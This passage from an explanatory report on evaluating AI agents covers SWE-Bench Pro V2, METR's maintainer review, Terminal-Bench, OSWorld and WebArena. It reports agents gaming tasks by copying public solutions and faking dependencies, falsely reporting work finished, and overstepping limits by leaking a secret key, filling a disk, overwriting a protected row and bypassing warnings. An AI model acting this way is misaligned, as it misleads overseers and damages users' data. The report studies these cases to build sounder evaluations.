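| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 changed tasks make up two thirds of the benchmark, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of the old grades were wrong. Most of the 228 repairs in the first row only adjusted grading files, for instance to run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. Excluding the first and last rows leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark's 731. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits sorted flaws differently.

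Faults in the grading software could still be serious. In one task, any correct solution had to update an example configuration file. The hidden tests changed the same file, so the old grader failed to install them. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs to such collisions.

### Keeping agents away from the solution

Even a fair test gives a misleading result if the agent can look up the answer. An *unearned pass* is a false pass or one that an agent reaches by a shortcut instead of the intended work. Shortcuts are a particular problem for benchmarks built from public projects, because the fixes are public too. In one set of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark,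 blocked such leaks and changed 186 of one model's passes to failures and 15 of its failures to passes.

V2 removes the later history from each repository. While the agent works, its machine can reach only the service that runs the model, and web search is off. Without these network limits, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the repository that the task came from. The limits make the test less realistic, since programmers and their agents normally read documentation online.

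As a second protection, V2 saves the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the *container* and runs the hidden tests there. The container is an isolated environment with the project's software installed. The original benchmark ran the tests in the container the agent had just used, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the grade. Testing in fresh copies exposed a few runs in which an agent could not download a piece of software and made an imitation instead. These attempts passed in the agents' own containers but failed in fresh ones. An imitation inside the code changes would carry over to the fresh copy, so Dan and colleagues also search the changes and the trajectories for signs of one.

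They also ran two controls that any evaluator can copy: the reference solution must pass every task, and an empty change must fail every task.

### What a score of 99.4% means

Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 tasks in V2 (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems tested, Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. The benchmark has reached *saturation* for frontier agents, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best ones. The results also suggest that flaws in the benchmark caused many earlier failures. Every earlier configuration had failed the same 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them.

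A saturated benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for detecting when an update has worsened an agent that used to solve every task. It also makes token use easier to compare. Kimi K3 solved about the same share of tasks in two different harnesses but used twice as many tokens per solved task in one of them. For harder comparisons, V2 includes 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 58.8% on them, compared with 94.9% on the full set. Dan and colleagues chose these tasks partly because models had failed them, so the scores are useful for ranking agents but don't estimate success on ordinary work.

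The 99.4% result also has limits that repairing the benchmark could not remove. The fixes are older than the models, so a model may have memorized them in training, which V2 can't prevent even though it stops an agent from looking them up. Each task also comes with a specification that engineers have checked for completeness, unlike most real requests.

### Fresh issues and newly written tasks

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench address contamination by continuously collecting new issues from GitHub. If a developer wrote a fix after a model's training ended, the model can't have learned it in training. The tests still come from the developer's pull request, so they can still be too narrow or too wide. Because the tasks change over time, an evaluator who compares this month's agent with last year's has to run both on the same tasks.

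Datacurve's DeepSWE instead uses 113 newly written tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, but its instructions are less than half as long. In the same audit that found errors in about a third of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts, DeepSWE's grader wrongly accepted 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%. These low rates are consistent with the idea that tests are fairer when they are written to judge any solution rather than to confirm a particular one. However, Datacurve's language-model judge produced the error rates for both benchmarks, and DeepSWE leaves out widely used languages such as Java and C++.

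In May 2026, models' scores ranged from 0% to 70% on DeepSWE, while the same models were within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. Datacurve suspects that models memorised the older SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but DeepSWE also requires much larger code changes, which would widen the gaps between models too. The scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations. In June, the firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

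The comparison also showed that instructions can make agents test their work less often. On DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in over 80% of runs without being asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, which told agents not to modify any tests, they did so in only 28% and 18% of runs, respectively. V2 dropped this instruction and has its grader restore the test files afterwards, which protects the grade without discouraging agents from testing. In V2's runs with three open models, those in which the agent tested after its last edit had roughly double the odds of success.

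### Whether maintainers would accept the code

All of these benchmarks decide success by running tests. In a real project, a person also reads the code and decides whether to merge it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, compared the two standards. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

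Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides every acceptance rate by this figure:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of changes that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% acceptance therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, maintainers' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below the test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

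Some rejections concerned style, needless length or the project's conventions, which the tests don't cover. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or did not solve the issue, so the tests had produced false passes. METR found few false fails, as maintainers would have merged a change that failed the tests in only one of the 27 issues where they reviewed such a change. Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, and a maintainer may reject working code for its style. Neither study measures the false-fail rate for the whole benchmark.

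METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current agents. The gap still shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues.

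### Grading against expert criteria

An evaluator who cares about the maintainer's standard can write it down as grading criteria. In FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding agent company Cognition, maintainers write criteria for correctness, tests, scope, style and quality. A change that fails to meet any blocking criterion scores zero.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai et al., 2026) extends this to everything the agent did and reported. The benchmark is named after L7, the grade of a staff engineer, who is expected to notice problems that a request leaves out. Engineers at or above this grade wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of them in private code from three companies. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster." The right response may be a code change, a review, or an explanation of why the obvious solution would do harm.

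Each task has a *rubric*, a hidden list of criteria that the grader judges one at a time. The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria in total, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria in the two most serious classes. These classes contain 374 criteria, 54% of which concern something other than whether the code works. The grader is another AI agent, GPT-6 Sol, which reads the trajectory and can run the code. For 44 tasks it also receives the results of automatic checks, usually the project's own tests, which it treats as evidence rather than as the grade.

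Tests can miss an agent's mistakes. In one task, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built the feature and wrote 267 tests for it, all of which passed, but the app already had this feature, and the agent had come across its code. A project that accepted the change would have had to maintain two systems for the same purpose. In another task, the agent must fix a spelling mistake in one line of a server configuration, and the rubric checks whether it warns that the correction could replace a running component.

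The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 52.2% of attempts. Heiner and colleagues built each task around a place where a frontier model had failed, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of staff engineers' work. No one answers an agent's questions during an attempt, and the agent can ask them only in its final report.

Rubrics solve one grading problem but create another, because the grader has to use judgment. On five tasks, three candidate grader models agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of individual criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. This is good evidence that such graders can match people. However, where the models were unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement, and GPT-6 Sol, which does the actual grading, was not one of the three candidates. Agreement on individual criteria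 is also a weak guide to agreement on whole attempts, because under this pass rule a single wrong verdict on a serious criterion can change whether the attempt passes.

### Simulated workplaces

Most software jobs involve finding out what people want. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) tests this by placing an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. The agent gets a short briefing and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions between them and write the code. Hidden tests grade the result.

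The two leading models pass about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but complete under 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completes eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completes seven, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article from the German trade site KIberblick. The agents have eight hours for each assignment, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average.

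Lei et al. analyzed where Claude Opus 5.5 lost requirements, which a single pass rate would not show. The agent sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never asked again. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

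But poor communication doesn't explain the low completion rate. When Lei and colleagues gave the models GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, the models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. The agents may be bad at finishing large changes, which would fit the false reports of finished work. Unfair tests could also keep the completion rate low. If each assignment had 100 tests and 1% of all tests were unfair, about 63% of assignments would contain at least one unfair test, and correct solutions to those assignments could fail.

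Having engineers attempt the assignments could help settle the question, but *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which compares SWE-CoWork with similar benchmarks, found no sign that anyone had done this. It also found no check in each run that the simulated colleagues behaved as intended. A language model plays the colleagues, and if it withheld a requirement by mistake, the agent would look worse. In their own benchmark of everyday office work, Barres and colleagues discard any run in which the scripted events did not happen as written, and 54 professionals did the same workdays as the agents. SWE-CoWork's results are useful for finding weaknesses in an agent, but without such checks its completion rate shouldn't be used to estimate how well agents would do in a real company.

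### Choices for someone building a test

The best source of tasks for most organisations is their own private code, because the fixes are not on the internet. Recently resolved issues are a good start, but the builder should rewrite each description until a colleague who has seen neither the fix nor the tests can solve the task from the text. This took about two hours per problematic task in V2, so it is practical for a set of 50 or 100 tasks. If the tests depend on the original developer's choices, the builder should write new ones that check behaviour, then try them on several different correct solutions and a few plausible wrong ones.

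A task description should give complete requirements if the evaluation tests whether an agent can carry out a change, and vague ones if it tests whether the agent can work out what to change. Running both versions of the same task, as Lei and colleagues did for two models, separates the two abilities. In the vague version, a person or program has to answer the agent's questions, and the benchmark's builder has to check those answers as carefully as the tests.

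Tests are enough for a first comparison of agents because they take few resources to run and, in a stable environment, give the same result each time. Before relying on an agent for real changes, the team should have its own reviewers look at a sample of changes that pass the tests, without telling them who wrote each one. The sample should include some human-written changes so the team can tell how strict its reviewers are. If reviewers keep rejecting changes for the same reasons, those reasons can become rubric criteria.

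The repository history given to the agent should end at the commit before the fix, network access should be blocked or limited to what the task needs, and grading should run in a fresh container. Agents should be free to write tests, but the grader should restore the original tests afterwards. Reading a few successful trajectories is also worthwhile, because the pass rate alone doesn't show whether an agent copied a solution.

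Anyone who publishes scores should also publish the evidence for them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail: what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests require, how the makers limited leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The paper applies this to companies' internal benchmarks as well, and criticises OpenAI for publishing its two audits without the task-level labels that others need to remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.

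## Evaluating agents that operate a computer

One OSWorld task is to install an extension in the code editor VS Code from a file on disk. An agent can do this in a *terminal*, the window where a user types commands, with the single line `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`. It can also use the *graphical user interface* (GUI), where it has to find the extensions panel, open the correct menu and pick the file in a dialog box.

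Both routes install the extension, but they need different skills. Terminal work depends on knowing commands and understanding their output. According to Terminal-Bench's launch post, this suits current agents because language models perform best with text. An agent that uses the GUI must also recognise the controls in a screenshot, click them accurately and notice whether the click had any effect. Success on the VS Code task therefore shows that an agent can use a GUI only if the evaluator knows the agent used it.

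### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute started in 2025, is the best-known test of terminal work. Each task has its own container, a written instruction, a human-written solution and a set of tests. The agent reads the instruction, types commands in the container and stops when it considers the work done or runs out of time. The tests then check the final state, but not the steps the agent took or the time and tokens it used.

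Since version 3.0, the tests have run in a second container. The grading software copies the agent's results there, such as a database snapshot, a compiled program, a mathematical proof or a musical score. As in SWE-Bench Pro V2, this protects the grade from tampering. It also lets the maintainers regrade old attempts after correcting a test. Before accepting a task, the maintainers run the known solution, a frontier agent and an agent that tries to cheat.

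Unlike SWE-Bench Pro V2, Terminal-Bench lets agents use the internet. It instructs them not to look for solutions to the task they are given, which Terminal-Bench's account of version 3.0 calls surprisingly effective. But this protects less than a network block, and the maintainers later removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

The benchmark has changed often:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
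|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Corrections to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 corrected, more time |

Version 2.1 followed an audit by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reported in *Benchmarks as Software*, that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the agents' order ($\rho = 0.958$).

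Version 3.0 addressed saturation with new tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on the new tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% and 21.1%. The gap between them grew from 4.9 points to 12.7.

For version 4.0, the maintainers gave every task a limit of eight hours, because some agents had been failing for lack of time. They also removed eight tasks. According to Terminal-Bench's account of the release, two were saturated, models refused to do two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Fable 5 scored 44.5% on this version, almost 11 points more than in July. Because the model was the same, the rise is not evidence of progress in AI.

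To prevent such mistakes, the version number now shows how a change affects old results. A new first number means the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so evaluators have to run their agents again. A new second number means only the grader has changed, so regrading the saved work is enough. If only the third number changes, the old scores still hold. Version 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated tests.

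*Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports separate runs, led by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. These differences are about as large as the 3.1-point margin, so neither table is enough to tell which of these models is best. On version 4.1, the agent Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%.

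Most of these tasks end with a file or program that the tests can examine. System administrators also have to repair services while people are using them, and Incident-Arena tests agents on repairing running systems. ITBench-AA covers only diagnosis. According to Artificial Analysis, the agent studies saved alerts and records from a failure and names the components responsible. An agent can do this well without being able to carry out the repair safely.

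### An OSWorld task from start to finish

OSWorld tests agents on a full Linux desktop with applications such as the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the browser Chrome. In one of its tasks, a user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too big to click on and wants to zoom out a little. An attempt goes like this:

1. The software starts a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated by another computer, from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of its state. Every attempt therefore begins with the same files and settings. A configuration file lists further preparations, which here include opening the spreadsheet at 260% zoom.
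2. The agent receives the instruction and a view of the screen.
3. It writes short Python commands that move the mouse or press keys. It might click on the zoom bar at the bottom of the window, look at the new screenshot and click again.
4. When the agent declares that it has finished, a script collects the files or settings that matter and passes them to an evaluation function. For this task, the function checks that the zoom level is lower than before.

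The function doesn't check how much lower the zoom level is. Epoch AI found that an agent would pass even if it shrank the spreadsheet to an unreadable 10%.

The first version of OSWorld appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks and 134 evaluation functions. Many evaluators use only 361 tasks, because eight depend on Google Drive and are hard to set up. Xie and colleagues reported that people completed 72.4% of the tasks, while the best agent completed 12.2%. The agents struggled mainly with finding the right place to click and knowing how the applications work.

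Even 12.2% may overstate what those agents could do. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the application lacks the feature the user wants, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that called every task impossible would score about 8% without operating the computer. An evaluator who includes impossible tasks should report the results on them separately.

### What OSWorld-Verified corrected

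The OSWorld team, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months fixing them.

Many of the problems came from live websites. Some had started blocking automated visitors, others had changed their layout, and an internet speed test site had removed the export button that one task required. XLANG Lab changed some graders to check the page's address instead of its layout, and replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones.

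Other tasks failed before the agent did anything. In one, the agent has to insert a picture at the cursor's position in a document. The setup script places the cursor by pressing the down key eight times, but on a slow machine it could do this before LibreOffice had finished loading. The cursor then stayed in the wrong place, so the agent's task no longer matched the one the grader checked. The new setup waits for LibreOffice to open.

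The graders also rejected correct work. In one task, the agent must double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. The repaired grader accepts the result whether or not the agent included that line in its selection. The team had also marked a few tasks as impossible that agents found a way to do, for example by installing an extension. XLANG Lab mostly repaired graders and left instructions unchanged, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with old ones.

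The best agent in July 2025 completed 60.8% of the repaired tasks. In August 2026, Intelligence-Indeed Agent led with 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official table. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run with at most 100 steps per task. Both agents scored well above the human result from 2024, but that result is a poor estimate of what an experienced user would score, because it comes from college students who worked on the unrepaired tasks, often in unfamiliar applications.

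### What OSWorld's tasks measure

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks when the best agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. They concluded that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the intended mouse work with commands and Python scripts. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet by looking at the screen to see which file is open and then editing the file with a short program.

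Current scores are good evidence that agents can handle simple work in a GUI. Claude 4 Sonnet's score of 43.9% in July 2025 could, in principle, have come almost entirely from the 45% of tasks that need little or no GUI work. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. Even if it passed all of those tasks, the remaining 41 points must have come from the other 55% of tasks, so it must have passed about three quarters of that group. This calculation is approximate because Epoch's percentages are estimates and some graders are too lenient.

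An agent without code tools can still avoid using the mouse by opening a terminal on the desktop and typing commands into it. The official table marks Claude Fable 5 as working without separate code actions, but that doesn't rule out this use of a terminal. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4, running without a code tool, install Python packages to build a spreadsheet. This may not matter to a developer who only wants finished work, but anyone testing whether the agent can operate a program that has no scripting interface should use tasks with such a program, or count the successes that relied on scripts.

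Many OSWorld tasks also test whether the agent can guess what the user meant. One instruction is to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean aligning the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the text boxes are grouped. One of Epoch's reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other worked out the intended meaning. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but an agent that guesses wrong may still be good at using presentation software.

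About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet, and about 10% have serious errors. For example, an agent searching for a rental car fails unless it sets both the pick-up and drop-off times to noon, which the user never mentioned. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit of five benchmarks for web and desktop agents, found that 15.3% of failure verdicts were wrong. The best agents score 86% to 90% on OSWorld, so their remaining failures may be due as much to the tasks as to the agents.

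### Speed and wasted steps

OSWorld gives the same score to an agent that zooms out with one click and one that spends ten minutes in the menus. *OSWorld-Human*, a 2025 study by Abhyankar and colleagues, adds the shortest sequence of actions a person found for each task. The median task needs six actions, such as clicks or key presses. Epoch AI notes that only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50.

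Abhyankar and colleagues compared 16 agents with these human sequences. Even the highest-scoring agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that a person finishes in a few minutes, and the model's planning and reflection took up most of that time. Late steps in a run took up to three times as long as early ones, so doubling the number of steps can more than double the time. The agents tested are old, but the same comparison works for any agent.

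A slow agent can also fail tasks that it understands. In a booking task from *OSWorld 2.0*, an advertisement moves around the screen. People can close it easily, but by the time the agent clicks where it saw the close button in a screenshot, the button has moved. Evaluators should record the time per task as well as the number of steps, since a harness that sends several actions at once can reduce the number of steps without finishing the work sooner.

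Final scores also don't show where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and a language model judges whether the agent reached each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The subgoal results can show a developer whether an agent makes more mouse mistakes or keyboard mistakes, which need different fixes.

### OSWorld 2.0 and longer work

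XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when the best agents already scored above 80% on the original. Its 108 tasks are complete pieces of work, such as filing an expense claim, editing a video or rebuilding a mechanical part from a drawing. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as a task in the first OSWorld. Trained annotators developed about 90% of the tasks from tutorials, online discussions and their own work.

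To avoid the problems of live websites, the team built 31 services of its own, including copies of an email inbox, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal. It controls what these services contain at the start and can inspect them at the end. The records belong to one user and are consistent across services, so a hotel charge in the bank account matches the receipt in the inbox. Agents can still browse the open web.

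In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent works. In one, which involves a spreadsheet of purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will follow outdated rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one approval, while GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

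Six tasks test whether the agent asks the user for help. Having a person answer in every run would be impractical, and different people would give different answers, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the user, answering from a fixed set of facts. One task is an application for an exchange visitor's certificate with the financial evidence missing. The agent has to request the evidence, but weaker agents submitted the application without it. The overall score barely reflects this skill, because an agent that never asks a question would lose at most six of the 108 tasks as a result. Evaluators who care about this skill should look at those six tasks separately or write more of them.

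The grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in any order. Most are ordinary checks of files and records. A language model handles the rest by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits the occasion. Its answers account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

### What binary and partial scores hide

OSWorld 2.0 averages both kinds of score over all tasks, so an agent's binary score is the percentage of tasks that it finishes.

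Suppose that an expense claim has ten checkpoints of equal weight: the employee number, the account code, the dates, the flight cost, the hotel cost, the meal allowance, the receipts, a change that arrived by email, an answer from the user, and the submission of the claim. Four attempts might end as follows:

| Attempt | Result | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every field is correct, but the agent never submits the claim | 0.9 | 0 |
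| B | The agent submits the claim with the wrong hotel cost | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | The agent enters the employee number and the dates, then stops | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | The agent submits a correct claim and deletes the user's original receipts | 1.0 | 1 |

A and C get the same binary score, although A is one click from the end and C has hardly begun. Their partial scores differ, but A and B get the same partial score even though the user can fix A in a second, while B may lead to a wrong payment that nobody notices. D gets full marks on both scores because no checkpoint covers the original receipts.

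Weights can express some of these differences, but the evaluator has to choose them. If submitting the claim counts four times as much as any other checkpoint, A's score drops to 9/13 (0.69) and B's rises to 12/13 (0.92), even though B may cause a wrong payment and A needs only a single click.

An average partial score doesn't show how many tasks an agent finished. An agent that meets nine of ten checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 90% and a binary score of 0%. Another agent might finish four tasks out of ten and meet four of ten checkpoints on each of the other six, for a partial score of 64% and a binary score of 40%. The first may be more useful to someone who checks and completes the work, provided the gaps are easy to find. The second is better for someone who wants to hand over whole tasks, but only if they can tell which tasks it finished.

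When a report gives both scores, a reader can calculate how far the agent got on the tasks it didn't finish. Let $B$ be the binary score, $P$ the partial score and $u$ the average partial score on unfinished tasks. Each finished task contributes a full point to $P$, so:

$$P = B + (1 - B)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{P - B}{1 - B}$$

### Why the best agent finished one task in five

In June 2026, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 was Claude Opus 4.8, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The formula gives $u = 0.43$, so the agent met less than half of the weighted checkpoints on an average unfinished task. Many attempts were far from complete, so a few strict checkpoints at the end can't explain most of its failures.

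Long tasks were the hardest to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no agent in the comparison completed any that take over 163 minutes. Short tasks could also be difficult. Only 11% of the tasks that a person can do in under half an hour were easy for agents, partly because some need quick reactions or a careful look at a picture or video.

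According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents mostly clicked and wrote code competently. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed new messages or submitted work without checking it. In the expense claim, one agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but it kept some details only in its reasoning and got them wrong when it submitted the report hundreds of steps later.

A low score on tasks with mid-task messages doesn't prove that the messages caused the failures, since an agent may fail before the first one arrives. XLANG Lab therefore sorted runs into those where the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, those where the difficulty stopped it, and those that didn't test it because the agent failed earlier or found a way around it. Evaluators can sort failed runs the same way to explain a low score, often by checking only the relevant part of the trajectory.

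Scores have risen since June. The table shows results from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. The values of $u$ are calculated from the formula. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons, and rises from high to extra high to maximum.

| Model and effort | Binary score | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
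| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 36.9% | 68.9% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Which setting is better can depend on which of the two scores is used. Claude Opus 5 finishes more tasks at high effort than at extra high effort, but its partial score is higher at extra high effort. Evaluators should decide which score matters before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily pick the one that favours their preferred agent.

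The top result is also uncertain. The same leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a binary score of only 31.4% and no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev, a company that keeps its own table, warns that published results mix different releases of the benchmark, step budgets and graders. The best binary score in Steel.dev's table is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3, which has 39.3% in Snorkel's table. The best agents therefore finish somewhere between a third and just under half of the tasks. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are missing from Snorkel's table and may do better.

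### Auditing harmful actions separately

A task's checkpoints cover what the user asked for but usually not damage elsewhere, such as the deleted receipts in attempt D. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has side-effect checks for some tasks and reports the results separately from the scores.

In one task, the agent must upload a project to a code-hosting site. The project's settings file contains a secret key, so an agent that uploads everything completes the task but exposes the key. In another task, an agent noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, filling the disk. A third agent met an unexpected message in LibreOffice, forced the program to close several times and ignored the warnings about recovering documents.

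XLANG Lab also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for workarounds. The agents extracted hidden data from applications in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. The second figure is hard to interpret because editing a file directly may be a sensible shortcut, and the original OSWorld gives full marks for it. Bypassing the interface becomes a safety problem when it lets the agent avoid a warning, an approval step or a limit. The instructions should therefore state which methods are allowed, so that the audit counts violations rather than unusual methods.

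Reporting serious harm separately keeps a good completion rate from hiding it. If the leaked key were one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that leaked it could still get a partial score of 96%. If the leak counted towards the binary score, the result would look like any other failure. The builder of a desktop test can list the files, accounts and messages that the agent has no reason to touch in each task, save a copy of them before the run and compare them afterwards. This finds deleted files and unwanted emails, but not data that the agent only read. The evaluator has to look for that in the trajectory.

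## Evaluating agents on websites

Evaluators can test web agents on self-hosted copies of websites or on the live web. Zhou and colleagues used copies for WebArena because live sites block automated visitors and change without notice, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues used live sites for the benchmark in *An Illusion of Progress?* because modern websites are so hard to copy in full that hosted benchmarks cover only a few.

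| | Hosted copies | Live websites |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Every attempt starts from the same saved state | Prices, stock and layouts differ between runs |
| Realism | A few sites with sampled data | Any public site, with its real content, delays and pop-ups |
| Safety | The agent can buy, post and delete freely | Orders and messages affect real people |
| Blocking | None, unless the evaluator adds it | A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors) can end a run |
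| Change over time | The site changes only when the evaluator updates it | Tasks and reference answers expire |
| Evidence for the grader | The page and the database behind it | Usually only what the browser shows |

Hosting the websites takes work, and evaluators often run only part of a benchmark. WebArena has 812 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of them because the data for WebArena's copy of Wikipedia could no longer be downloaded. *WAREX* (2025) covers 660, leaving out the map tasks, and *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) covers 581 tasks that each use a single site. A report of a WebArena score should therefore list the tasks that the evaluation left out.

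Copies also run more smoothly than real sites. When *WAREX* added network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to three web benchmarks, agents' success rates dropped significantly. An evaluator who hosts a site can add such faults and repeat them for every agent.

The choice of hosted sites is growing. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 applications, and the best agent tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completes 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps. In *WebArena-Infinity*, Zhou (2026) used AI agents to build ten working environments, with 1,260 tasks, from user manuals and similar material. Generated sites may have bugs, so someone should complete a sample of the tasks by hand before blaming an agent for failing them.

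### How WebArena grades an attempt

In one WebArena task, the agent must ask on a forum "whether I need a car in NYC". The forum is a working imitation of Reddit with posts sampled from the real site. A script first resets the forum to a fixed start state. The agent must then find the section for New York, write the post and submit it, using an account with its own history and permissions.

The grader for this task is a short program that finds the newest post in the final state, opens its page and extracts the text. The attempt passes if the page's address contains `/f/nyc` and the text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route through the site, but its post must include that phrase, so "Do I need a car in New York City?" fails and "I have a car in NYC" passes.

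Other tasks use other checks:

| Check | Example task | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
| Required text | Find the name and email that belong to a phone number | The answer contains both |
| Comparison by a model | Compare walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges that the answer means the same as the reference |
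| Address | Show the code changes waiting for my review | The browser ends at the exact address of that list |
| Program | Post the question about the car | The post is in the right section and contains the required words |

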